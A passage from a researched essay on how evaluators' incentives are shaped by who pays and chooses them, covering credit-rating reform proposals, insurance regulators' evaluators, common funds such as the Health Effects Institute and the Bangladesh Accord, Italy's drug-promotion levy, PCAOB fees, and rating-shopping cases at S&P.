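Senator Al Franken of Minnesota was the main sponsor of the plan that the Senate passed in 2010. It covered only structured finance. The full text appears in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*, which the agency published in May 2011. The new system would have worked as follows:

1. The SEC would create a Credit Rating Agency Board and appoint its first members for four years. Most would represent investors. At least one seat each would go to issuers, rating agencies and an independent member.
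2. Rating agencies would apply to the board for approval to rate particular kinds of security.
3. An issuer could not ask an agency for a first rating. It would send its request to the board, which would choose an approved agency.
4. The board would design the method of selection after considering options such as a lottery or rotation. It could not take account of which agency the issuer preferred.
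5. The chosen agency could refuse, but it would have to explain why in writing. The SEC would publish the explanations each year.
6. The issuer would pay a "reasonable" fee. Agencies could set their own fees unless the board decided to regulate them.
7. The board would evaluate each agency at least once a year and could give more work to those that performed well.

Under a lottery, as in Gujarat, an agency would no longer lose future assignments by giving a strict rating. Rewarding accuracy would also help agencies win assignments through honest work. The plan did not change who paid or create a common fund. Its drafters evidently considered the choice of agency the more serious problem.

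Under the proposal, an issuer that had its assigned rating could still buy as many others as it liked. It would have to tell the public which rating came from the assigned agency, and the law would forbid anyone to pass off another rating as the assigned one. These rules would help investors who distrusted purchased ratings, but they would not stop an issuer from adding a favorable second rating.

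Americans for Financial Reform supported assignment but identified another loophole. An issuer that was assigned a strict agency could withdraw the security, slightly rearrange the pool of loans and resubmit it in the hope of getting a more lenient agency. The group wanted the board to watch for this. Under a simple lottery, the board could reduce the problem by sending a resubmitted pool to the same agency, though it would still have to decide how much a pool must change to count as new.

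Even if a perfect lottery assigned agencies to issuers, an agency that could sell an issuer other services would still have a reason to please it. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* discusses research by Baghai and Becker on India, where regulators began requiring agencies in 2010 to disclose whether they had other business with the issuers they rated. Such business can be large. In 2015, Moody's reported $2.3 billion in ratings revenue and another $1.2 billion from its analytics division.

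### What Congress asked the SEC to do

The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, took effect in July 2010 without the Senate's board. Section 939F instead gave the SEC two years to study the idea and report to Congress. Under the same section, the SEC "shall, by rule" then establish a system that prevents issuers from choosing who first rates their structured products.

The same sentence qualifies this apparent command with the words "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The provision, still in the US Code as *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), also directs the SEC to adopt the Senate's system unless it decides that an alternative would serve the public better. It sets a deadline for the study but not for the rule.

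The SEC asked for comments on the Senate's system and on four other ways to pay for ratings:

- **Investor-owned agency.** Large investors would set up their own agency. Issuers would need one rating from it and one from an agency of their choice.
- **Transaction fees.** Buyers and sellers would pay a small charge whenever a security was issued or traded, and the agency would collect this income over the security's life.
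- **Designation.** Any agency could rate a security. The issuer would pay into a fund, and the security's holders would decide which agencies should receive the money.
- **User pays.** Anyone who held a rated security or relied on its rating in a contract would have to pay for it, and auditors would check that they had done so.

The designation model comes closest to a common fund. It also addresses free riding, since the issuer's money pays for ratings that investors value. But investors would be judging agencies whose ratings affect the price of their own holdings, so a strict agency might lose income after a downgrade. With transaction fees, an agency would earn more from securities that trade often, whether or not its ratings were right.

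Both sides lobbied the SEC in person. Its *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study* lists a meeting with S&P in May 2012 and two with Franken that July, one of which Senator Charles Schumer also attended.

The report reached Congress on December 18, 2012, almost five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff considered three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing data-sharing rule and new ways of paying agencies. They doubted that assignment would do much to reduce ratings shopping while issuers could still buy additional ratings. They also warned that some agencies might refuse to take part and that investors might continue to rely on the same few agencies. The only next step they recommended was a roundtable.

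The SEC held the roundtable on May 14, 2013, with one panel on each of the three options, according to its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page. The meeting produced no assignment rule. Section 939F may have made this outcome likely by giving the SEC broad discretion and no deadline on a contested proposal.

### The arguments over an assignment board

Some investors and rating agencies supported the Senate's plan, but most companies in the securitization market opposed it, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). DBRS, a rating agency that had only about 3% of outstanding structured ratings in 2011 and could have gained work from a lottery, also opposed it. It called a central system for hiring agencies "neither necessary nor appropriate".

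One concern was that agencies would stop competing on quality. If each approved agency's share of the work depended only on its size, hiring better analysts would not earn it more. The Senate's answer was to link assignments to performance, but that requires a reliable measure of accuracy. It may take years to find out that a mortgage security's rating was wrong, whereas an engineer can repeat a pollution reading within days.

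The period over which agencies are judged can also distort their ratings. The SEC asked whether agencies judged over long periods might rate too low in order to avoid later downgrades, while those judged over short periods might rate too high. Americans for Financial Reform proposed that the board also examine agencies' methods, analysis and training. That would let the board judge agencies sooner, but it would need enough expertise to recognise a poor method before it failed.

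The Financial Services Roundtable argued that the board would have conflicts of its own. A politician from a farming state, for example, might press the board to avoid an agency that viewed loans for farm equipment unfavourably. The group also said that anyone with enough knowledge to serve on the board would probably have ties to the industry. The Senate's text banned gifts to board members and staff and required them to disclose job talks, but it could not remove the interests of the groups that members represented. Even the investor majority might favour lenient ratings if these reduced the capital investors had to hold.

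The Roundtable also feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement and do less checking themselves. The Senate had anticipated this by requiring every assigned rating to state that no federal agency had evaluated or approved it. The Roundtable doubted that investors would believe the disclaimer, and pointed to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as examples of how government involvement shapes investors' expectations.

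The Roundtable's most practical objection was that issuers hire the agencies that investors demand. If the board assigned an issuer to an agency that investors did not trust, the security might not sell. This is a good argument for letting issuers add a second rating, but that would also bring back the ratings shopping that assignment was supposed to end. A board could avoid this dilemma only if investors trusted every agency on its list, so how well it approved agencies would matter as much as the fairness of its lottery. The Roundtable's members both bought and created structured securities, so they had an interest on both sides of the question.

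The Roundtable objected to the cost, warning that the board would have to monitor hundreds of thousands of securities. Americans for Financial Reform argued in a letter sent the same day that the costs of a new regulatory scheme are often much easier to count than its benefits, and that faulty ratings had contributed to an enormous misallocation of capital. Neither group had evidence from a working system.

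### Sharing data with agencies the issuer did not hire

The SEC had already adopted a less intrusive measure in 2009, an amendment to its Rule 17g-5. When an issuer hires an agency to rate a structured product, the agency must list the deal on a password-protected website that other registered agencies can consult. The issuer must promise to post everything it gives the hired agency on a second website at the same time. Agencies that were not hired can then use the same information to publish their own ratings, which might expose an inflated one.

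This raises *q*, the chance that someone detects a false report, and leaves the issuer free to choose its agency. The Financial Services Roundtable preferred it to assignment for that reason. It also lets investors commission a rating from an agency they choose.

The rule's weakness is that it gives the second agency data but no fee, and rating a complex pool of loans is expensive. An agency that depends on issuers for its other work also has little reason to embarrass one without being paid. The SEC asked whether agencies had enough time to produce a rating before a deal closed. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, wanted to open the data much more widely so that people outside the registered agencies could publish opinions. Xia's findings on Egan-Jones suggest that a second opinion can discipline an agency, but Egan-Jones had subscribers who paid for its ratings.

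### Rotation and double ratings in Europe

The European Union chose to require a second rating and to limit how long an issuer could keep the same agency. Its 2013 regulation applies the limit only to re-securitisations, which are securities built from other securitised debt. An agency can generally work for an issuer on these products for up to four years, and must then wait as long as its contract lasted before doing so again. The European Commission had proposed applying the limit to a much wider range of ratings.

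Rotation limits how many years of fees an agency can lose by being strict. In the rehiring model, a client worth $100,000 a year indefinitely had future business worth $900,000. If the agency can work for only three more years, that figure falls to about $244,000. If an adverse report would halve the chance of keeping the client, it would cost the agency about $122,000 instead of $450,000. The cost would fall to zero in the final year, provided the agency did not hope to return later. But the issuer still chooses the replacement, so a reputation for leniency remains valuable.

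The double-rating rule applies to structured products generally and requires the issuer to hire at least two independent agencies, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable opinion. In the earlier illustration with three honest agencies, an issuer that published the best two assessments would still inflate the average rating by 0.42 notches, but investors who relied on the lower of the two would see no inflation on average. With five agencies to choose from, even the second-best assessment would be half a notch too high. The benefit of a double rating therefore depends on how many agencies the issuer can consult and which rating investors and regulators use.

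### Insurance regulators hire their own evaluators

US insurance regulators went further and chose the evaluators themselves. Insurers must hold capital against losses on their investments, and regulators had used credit ratings to decide how much. After the agencies downgraded many mortgage securities, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, hired the asset manager PIMCO in 2009 to estimate losses on securities backed by home loans. In 2010 it hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgages.

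Neither firm depended on the issuers for this work, and an issuer could not shop for a better estimate. But both firms managed investors' money in bond markets, so they had financial interests of their own. The larger problem was how the regulators used the estimates.

The new system set capital according to the losses that insurers should expect and no longer required a buffer against unexpected losses, which is the main purpose of holding capital. *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (2022), by the economists Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi, compared mortgage securities with other investments that agencies had downgraded and found that insurers became much more likely to keep the mortgage securities. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (2021), by Kathleen Weiss Hanley and Stanislava Nikolova, also found that the change reduced the capital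 insurers needed.

The reform corrected how the evaluator was chosen, but it also relaxed the capital rule that used the evaluation. An unbiased estimate of expected losses cannot protect policyholders if the regulator requires too little capital to cover a bad year. Insurers had good reason to welcome this system, and they could benefit from it without influencing PIMCO or BlackRock.

### The dispute over private ratings

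Regulators continued to rely on ratings for most other bonds, and ratings shopping has become a concern again as insurers buy more private loans. Many of these loans have a private rating, which the agency shows only to the borrower, the investors and their regulators. The borrower or the fund manager that arranges the loan can choose the agency. Because these ratings are not public, rival agencies and outside researchers cannot easily challenge them.

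In 2023, NAIC analysts compared private ratings with their own assessments of the same securities and found that the private ratings were nearly three notches higher on average. The comparison was small, and the gap does not show which opinion is correct, but it raised the possibility that some insurers were holding too little capital.

The argument became more public in November 2025, when Colm Kelleher, chairman of the Swiss bank UBS, accused US insurers of shopping among small agencies and warned of a risk to the financial system. Defenders of private ratings reply that the agencies are registered with the SEC, that a small agency is not necessarily lenient, and that borrowers have legitimate reasons to keep their finances confidential. Egan-Jones, whose investor-paid ratings had apparently made S&P more careful, has since become a major supplier of private ratings, and a change in customers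 can change an agency's independence.

Since January 2026, the NAIC's analysts have been able to challenge a rating that an insurer uses to calculate its capital if their own assessment is at least three notches lower. The rule also covers private ratings, and a challenge does not require the issuer's consent. But insurers can still buy loans whose arrangers chose the agency, and the analysts could not challenge a rating inflated by only one or two notches.

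## Common funds, levies and escrow accounts

When US insurance regulators hired PIMCO and BlackRock, they took the choice of evaluator away from the companies that sold the securities. An intermediary can also take over paying the evaluator. It may be a private institution, a charity or a public agency, and how much protection it offers depends on what else it controls.

In an escrow arrangement, one client deposits the fee for one job with a neutral holder before the work starts. The holder pays the evaluator on delivery, whatever the result. A common fund collects money from many payers, and a separate body uses it to pay evaluators. A levy can also finance such a fund, with a law setting who must pay and on what basis.

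| | Who sets the budget | Who selects the evaluator | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The client and evaluator, or the holder's price list | Usually the client | The client, by not ordering another job |
| Common fund | The body running the fund, within what payers agree to give | Usually the body running the fund | Any payer, once its commitment ends |
| Levy | The legislature or a regulator | Usually a public body | The legislature or a regulator |

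Escrow is the weakest of the three because it protects the fee for the current job but leaves the client free to hire someone else next year. In the earlier model of rehiring, an honest report cost the evaluator $450,000 in expected future business. If the client could also refuse to pay a $200,000 fee for the finished job, an honest report would cost $650,000. At a 5% chance of detection, the loss needed to deter a false report would then rise from $9 million to $13 million. Escrow brings these figures back to $450,000 and $9 million.

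If a common fund also selects the evaluators, it can remove the client's remaining pressure on them. But the fund then becomes their new client, and they have to worry about what its managers want to hear.

### Where escrow is in use

The clearest working example is commercial arbitration, in which companies hire private judges to settle a dispute. Under the 2021 rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), the two sides normally deposit equal shares of the expected costs with the ICC. The ICC's court sets the arbitrators' fees, based mainly on the amount in dispute, and the ICC pays the arbitrators whichever side wins. The rules forbid private fee agreements between a party and an arbitrator.

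The ICC controls arbitrators' fees but leaves much of the choice of arbitrators to the parties paying the fees. In a case with three arbitrators, each side usually nominates one, so an arbitrator who wants future nominations may still care about a reputation for being sympathetic to, for example, companies or states.

US federal judges can similarly appoint their own expert witnesses and order the parties to share the cost, though they seldom do. True escrow, which holds one client's fee for one evaluation, is mostly untried outside dispute resolution. Neither Gujarat's central pool nor any of the four schemes described below works this way. For credit ratings, product tests and AI evaluations, escrow is at most a proposal.

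### Hiding the payer from the expert

Christopher Robertson, a law professor, proposed a stronger intermediary in *Blind Expertise* (2010). In a US lawsuit, each side normally hires its own expert, and lawyers can interview several before choosing one. Under Robertson's plan, a litigant would instead pay an intermediary, which would select a qualified expert and send them the case file. The expert would write an opinion without knowing which side had asked for it. The litigant could then call the expert as a witness or drop the opinion.

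The plan addresses unconscious bias directly, since experts cannot favour a client whose identity they don't know. There is good evidence that experts favour the side they think they are working for. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence.

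In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (2012), Robertson and David Yokum showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. In the control version, neither expert was blind, and 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. In other versions, one of the two was blind. A blind expert for the patient roughly doubled the odds of a negligence verdict, and one for the doctor roughly halved them. From 46%, that is a rise to about 63% or a fall to about 30%. Blind experts also changed the simulated damages by more than $100,000.

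These results give litigants a selfish reason to use the system, because a blind expert is more persuasive. They do not show whether the verdicts became more accurate, and a staged video leaves out the jury's deliberations.

The litigant's right to drop an opinion also allows evaluator shopping. If 30% of honest experts would support a weak claim, a litigant who secretly bought three blind opinions would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one that supported it. The intermediary would have to limit the number of requests or tell the court how many the litigant had made.

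Blinding also needs at least two possible clients with different interests. A laboratory that tests a car seat can usually guess that the manufacturer wants the seat to pass, even if the laboratory isn't told who is paying.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a US nonprofit, is a common fund whose main payers have opposing interests. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum (2022), HEI's president at the time, said in the talk *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that poor relations between the industry and its regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had led to "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the chief executives of the vehicle companies agreed to fund research together, and HEI opened in 1980.

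The EPA and the vehicle industry give money to the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which passes it to research teams, mostly at universities. Sponsors suggest topics and renew their support every five years, based on a new research plan. They also approve the members of HEI's board, who cannot be affiliated with them. The board appoints two scientific committees, and these appointments do not need the sponsors' approval.

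According to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), the institute's research committee invites applications on a topic, and outside experts score them. The committee evaluates the best applications and recommends some to the board, which approves both the selection and the process behind it. When a study is finished, a separate review committee that had no part in choosing or supervising it examines the final report and publishes a critical commentary alongside it.

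The researchers can publish in journals without HEI's input, before or after this review. The National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023), a record of the workshop where Greenbaum spoke, adds that HEI publishes all results, positive and negative. HEI also refuses to take policy positions, because its board fears that people would read its later studies as support for those positions.

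Sponsors have the most influence when research priorities are set. They can press for research on one pollutant and show no interest in another, and a fair review cannot make up for a study that nobody commissioned. The research committee makes the final decision, but its members know that the sponsors will decide in a few years whether to renew their funding.

Even so, HEI has published findings that were unwelcome to the companies that fund it. Three teams it selected studied 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans, and found links between low levels of fine-particle pollution and ill health, which can support stricter limits. Another study exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone and found few effects on the heart and circulation, a result more convenient for industry. Most of this account comes from HEI and its former president, so it is better evidence of how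 the system is meant to work than of how often sponsors get what they want.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known work repeated other people's research on air pollution and death rates. In 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues published the Harvard Six Cities Study, which followed 8,111 adults in the northeast and midwest of the US for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A 1995 study by C. Arden Pope and colleagues found a difference of 17%, using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults.

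The EPA relied on both studies in 1997 when it set new limits on fine particles, those less than 2.5 micrometres across. Members of Congress and industry groups attacked the methods, and some demanded the raw data. Supporters of the researchers replied that participants had been promised confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered access to their data.

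HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition to choose a team and selected one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board of scientists and interested parties suggested questions early on. A special panel of HEI's review committee examined the final report. Neither the original researchers nor the sponsors chose the team or its reviewers.

The team first audited a sample of the original data and reran the original analyses. For the Six Cities Study, it found a relative risk of 1.28, meaning a 28% higher death rate, compared with 1.26 in the original. For the American Cancer Society study, it found 1.18, compared with 1.17. The auditors found some errors in how the studies had coded or included participants, but correcting them made little difference.

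The second part tested whether other reasonable methods would produce the same answer. Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports that most did, with several exceptions:

- When the team allowed for the decline in fine particles during the Six Cities Study, the link with deaths became much weaker, though it remained statistically significant.
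- In the American Cancer Society data, adjusting for similarities between nearby cities also weakened the link.
- Sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, had its own association with deaths, and including it reduced the apparent effect of fine particles.

The reviewers also warned that no single study of this kind can establish cause and effect. Greenbaum later summarised the project as confirming the original conclusions. That is fair for the main finding, but the full report also contained some findings that industry could use, particularly on sulphur dioxide.

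The reanalysis is a thorough back-check, and it shows an advantage of having payers on opposite sides. The EPA needed the studies to hold up, while many companies would have benefited if the studies had failed. Either side could have objected to a team that looked partial to the other. A fund that collects only from companies with the same interest would need someone else to raise such objections.

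### HEI's funding in 2025 and 2026

The Health Effects Institute aims for equal core funding from government and industry, but government funding has fallen. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), EPA grants for the institute's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed close to $5.25 million. Some of the industry money may have gone to energy research, which oil and gas companies also support, so these figures do not show the exact balance between the two sources in the air pollution programme.

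HEI's total revenue rose slightly, to $13.3 million, because EPA payments for energy research more than doubled to $5.1 million. But HEI funds its programmes separately, and it spent $2.5 million more than it received.

Timing may explain part of the drop in the EPA grants. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* lists a five-year grant of $25 million that ended on March 31, 2025. The next grant did not start until September 1, according to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal spending data. That grant, which covers 2026, is worth $15 million and runs until August 2030. It averages $3 million a year, compared with $5 million a year under the old one.

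That is a 40% cut before adjusting for inflation. The EPA had also awarded HEI $25 million over five years in 2011 (EPOnline, *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality*, 2011). The grant record gives no reason for the lower amount and does not connect it to any finding. A public funder can have commercial aims of its own. The EPA's goals for the award, as listed in the grant record, include restoring "American energy dominance" and bringing back car industry jobs, as well as clean air.

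### The Bangladesh Accord

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh made contributing to a common fund a contractual duty. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had inspected factories in the building without identifying the danger. A month later, clothing brands and trade unions began signing the Accord, a five-year agreement that eventually covered more than 200 companies and about 1,600 factories.

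Inspectors evaluated the factories, and the brands that bought from those factories paid for the inspections. Each brand contributed according to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. A steering committee controlled the budget and appointed a chief safety inspector. The committee had equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

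The 2013 agreement required the inspector to be independent of the companies, unions and factories. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's work without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The committee also had to publish inspection reports, normally within six weeks, along with a plan for repairs. A factory could not choose another inspector or pay for a better report, and no single brand could suppress a bad report.

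By October 2014 the inspectors had visited more than 1,100 factories and found over 80,000 safety problems. The Accord later reported that factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many they would have fixed anyway. Brands had also promised to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, so the payment system was only part of the pressure.

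The brands wanted to avoid another disaster, but a closed factory could delay their orders, and repairs could raise prices. The unions' seats on the committee gave workers a say over money that came from the brands. Unions could also take a brand to binding arbitration. They did so twice over factory repairs, and one of the brands settled for $2.3 million.

Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted local control. After a long court dispute, the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi nonprofit, took over the inspections in June 2020. Its board seats are split equally among brands, unions and factory owners, so the change gave the owners a third of the seats on the body that oversees inspections of their own factories. However, the council kept a chief safety officer with independent authority over inspections.

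The brands' legal commitments moved to a separate agreement, the International Accord, in September 2021. Brands pay into it, and it supports the council's work in Bangladesh. A new version took effect in November 2023 for three years, with automatic renewal for another three, and the programme has expanded to Pakistan. Since the handover, control of the inspections has changed more than the source of the money.

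### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Italy used a levy to pay for drug research that manufacturers had little reason to sponsor. Article 48 of a 2003 decree created the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) and required drug companies to declare each year what they had spent on promoting medicines to doctors and other health workers. They must pay the agency 5% of that amount, excluding the cost of promotional staff.

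By law, half of the proceeds buys certain drugs for patients with rare or serious diseases, and the other half supports independent information about medicines, safety monitoring and research, including trials that compare one drug with another. AIFA invites proposals from universities, hospitals and research institutes and selects among them with help from scientific reviewers. The companies do not choose the questions or the researchers. In its first three calls, from 2005 to 2007, the agency funded more than 100 studies.

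The ShortHER trial shows what such a fund can pay for. It tested whether nine weeks of trastuzumab, an expensive breast cancer drug, worked as well as the standard year. A manufacturer would not normally pay to find out whether patients could use much less of its product, but the fund's income did not depend on the answer. Pierfranco Conte and colleagues reported in 2018 that, among 1,254 patients, 85% in the short-treatment group were alive and free of disease after five years, compared with 88% in the one-year group. The trial could not show that the shorter course was as good, although patients who received it had fewer heart problems.

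The levy funds only a small part of drug research, and companies still sponsor most of the trials they use to win approval for new medicines. The amount it raises depends on how much companies spend on promotion and how they classify that spending. AIFA has not issued a call for research every year, so independent researchers are not guaranteed regular work even though companies must keep paying the levy.

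### The fee that supports US audit oversight

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines the firms that audit companies listed in the US. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, and funded it with an annual fee on listed companies. Each company's fee depends on its share of the total market value of the companies that must pay:

*company's fee* = *total fee for listed companies* × (*company's market value* / *combined market value*).

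Companies worth $75 million or less are exempt from the PCAOB's fee, and investment funds have a higher threshold. Since 2010, brokers and dealers have paid a separate share. A company cannot easily refuse to pay, because the PCAOB's rules bar auditors from issuing a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue.

This money pays for oversight of auditors, but each company still pays for its own audit and can usually replace its auditor. In the rehiring model, PCAOB inspections raise the chance of detection, *q*, but an auditor can still lose future work by issuing an adverse report.

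No single listed company can cut off the PCAOB's income, but the SEC approves its budget and appoints its members. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC has also been able to remove them without cause. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled in June that the proposal did not qualify for the budget bill that contained it, and the PCAOB survived. Its chair resigned the next month at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members in January 2026, and approved a budget about a tenth smaller than the previous year's.

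### Can large contributors still threaten to leave?

Pooling money weakens any one payer's threat to withdraw when there are many payers of similar size. The Health Effects Institute's (HEI) 2025 report lists 19 vehicle and engine companies among its sponsors. If they all contributed equally, losing one would cost HEI about 5% of their combined support. HEI had 24 such sponsors when the GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed it in *Air Quality Standards* (1986), and 28 in 2000. An undated list on its *HEI Sponsors* page has 24, including Caterpillar, John Deere, Kia, Mazda and PACCAR, which the 2025 report does not list.

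Pooling offers less protection if one payer supplies half the money or if the companies act together. HEI's experience supports the objection to that extent, although its largest recent funding cut came from the government. Even without an explicit threat from a payer, a fund's managers may avoid a controversial topic because they know when the next renewal is due.

A contract like the Bangladesh Accord prevents brands from leaving mid-term, but they can decline to sign the next agreement. Companies subject to a levy don't have that option. An Italian drug company cannot withhold its 5% over an unwelcome trial, nor can a listed company withhold its fee to punish the PCAOB.

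The payers of a levy can still jointly lobby the government to reduce it, redirect the money or abolish the body that spends it. This is harder than cancelling a contribution and usually happens in public. But if it succeeds, the body can lose its whole budget at once, as nearly happened to the PCAOB in 2025. The proposed AI Assessment Fund would face the same choice between contributions that companies can withdraw and a levy that politicians can change.

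A reserve offers some protection under either system. At the end of June 2025, HEI had net assets of $5.9 million, about four and a half months of its spending. Donors had restricted the use of $3.8 million of that. The remaining $2.1 million would have lasted less than seven weeks, which is hardly long enough to replace a major sponsor that left.

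## Fixed fees and bans on pay that depends on the result

A fixed fee is easier to introduce than a common fund because it needs no new institution. The client and the evaluator agree on a price before the work starts, and the client pays it whatever the result. In the earlier model of rehiring, banning the $50,000 bonus for a pass would remove only a tenth of what an honest report costs the evaluator. The rest comes from the possible loss of future work, which a fixed fee does not prevent.

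The client can also reward the evaluator by buying other services from it. A fixed fee, meanwhile, gives the evaluator an incentive to do less work, since it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. A laboratory that charges $100,000 for tests costing $80,000 makes $20,000 if it does them all and $60,000 if it does half. The Gujarat experiment combined its flat fee with back-checks to guard against this.

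US rules already forbid fees that depend on the result of a company audit, and the proposed FRONTIER Act has a similar clause for AI evaluators. Credit rating agencies operated for years without such a ban.

### The 2008 agreements on mortgage ratings

Before the financial crisis, a rating agency usually earned money on a mortgage deal only if the bank selling the deal hired the agency, so banks could shop for ratings at little cost. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, found that banks could get free previews from several agencies, and even discuss with each how to structure the deal, before hiring the one that offered the best rating.

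In June 2008 Cuomo reached agreements with S&P, Moody's and Fitch. According to Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008), each agency would charge for its review whether or not the bank hired it. An agency that gave a strict opinion would no longer lose its whole fee, and a bank would have to pay for each extra opinion. The agencies would also disclose every deal they reviewed, so that investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency but not hired it.

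The price of an extra opinion was unlikely to deter a bank by itself. CBS News' *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies* cites an official inquiry's estimate that agencies earned $250,000 to $500,000 for rating each collateralized debt obligation, a security backed by other debt. On a $1 billion deal, three fees of $500,000 would be 0.15% of the money raised. The agreements required banks to pay only part of the fee in advance, so an agency still earned more if the bank hired it.

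Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled a stronger version of the plan, in which the issuer pays the whole fee before the agency starts work. In their model, an agency that privately considers a security bad will say so if

*fee for publishing a good rating* < *e* × *p* × *L*.

Here *e* is the chance that the agency's private assessment is right, *p* is the chance that a bad security defaults, and *L* is the value of the business the agency loses if a default exposes its lie. With *e* at 90%, *p* at 20% and a fee of $300,000, the agency will be honest only if *L* is more than about $1.7 million. If the issuer has already paid, the agency gains nothing by lying, so even the risk of a small loss of reputation is enough to keep it honest.

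The issuer can still collect two honest opinions and publish the better one. Bolton and colleagues therefore propose requiring agencies to publish every rating they were paid for in advance. In their model, this protects investors who take ratings at face value, but issuers respond by buying only one rating, because they can no longer hide a bad one. Bolton and colleagues also warn that advance payment could give an agency less reason to investigate carefully. Their model leaves out repeat business, which an issuer could use to reward an agency for a favourable rating.

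The agreements never had a fair test. They ran for 42 months and covered only securities backed by non-prime home loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*. That market had already collapsed, and the agencies said they had no new securities of this kind to rate. The agreements had expired by the time Cuomo's successor, Eric Schneiderman, began examining compliance in February 2013. An official told reporters that there appeared to have been little effort to monitor them.

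Free previews continued in commercial property, which the agreements did not cover. *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information* (Chu, 2013) models deals from 2000 to 2010 as auctions. Issuers typically consulted all three large agencies, which charged little or nothing for a preliminary opinion. An agency improved its chance of winning the job by accepting a thinner cushion against losses for the AAA tranche.

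Chu estimated the agencies' actual beliefs from their assessments of individual loans, which each agency released only after the issuer had chosen it. On average, the winning agencies' beliefs implied that the AAA tranche deserved about Baa3, nine notches lower. That figure depends on the auction model, but the estimated beliefs helped predict later losses even after Chu accounted for the published ratings.

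Brooks (2014) reported in *Morningstar* that by 2014 issuers were inviting up to six agencies to review a pool of commercial mortgages. In one deal that year, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs sought several preliminary opinions but hired only Kroll, a newer agency, to rate some of the riskier bonds. Kroll downgraded those bonds in 2017, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017). One downgrade doesn't prove that the original rating was inflated. But *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* found that in structured finance after the crisis, new agencies gave higher ratings than established ones, and established agencies gave higher ratings where issuers shopped around more.

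Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, examined 12,469 European tranches issued between 1998 and 2018. After the reforms, which included Europe's double-rating rule, the prices of tranches with fewer published ratings still showed signs of shopping. Investors stopped treating perfect agreement between agencies as a warning that the agencies had given the issuer what it wanted, but the researchers cannot tell whether the rules or the crisis caused this change.

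### Keeping sales staff away from rating decisions

A rating agency's own staff can pass a client's displeasure on to its analysts. In August 2014 the SEC voted 3–2 for new rules on rating agencies, as reported in Treasury & Risk's *Credit Raters Face New SEC Rules* (2014). One rule bars an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helps determine it also takes part in sales or marketing, or is influenced by sales considerations. The ban took effect in June 2015. A small agency can apply for an exemption if separating the two roles is impractical, according to the SEC's *August 2014 Amendments to Existing Rules and New Rules*.

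A dispute at S&P shows how hard the rule is to apply. In July 2017 an issuer hired the agency to rate securities backed by jumbo mortgages, which are home loans too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. S&P had not rated such a deal in more than two years, and a member of its commercial staff called the job a "big win". The analysts told the issuer that a AAA rating required a cushion against losses of 0.60% and that the deal, with 0.65%, qualified. On August 4 they found that their criteria actually required 0.75%.

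The issuer threatened to drop S&P from the deal and end the relationship. Over the next five days, commercial staff repeatedly contacted the analysts. S&P's compliance department screened these emails and listened to the calls, but the screening failed. One compliance official deleted a sentence from one email about the "major ramifications" for S&P's return to the market, but another then sent the analysts the full email.

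The night before a rating committee met, the analysts worked late on a feature of the deal that the issuer had urged them to consider. They concluded that it supplied the missing 0.10%. Their analysis relied on a 15-year economic outlook, while S&P's official outlook covered no more than five years. The committee unanimously approved the AAA rating.

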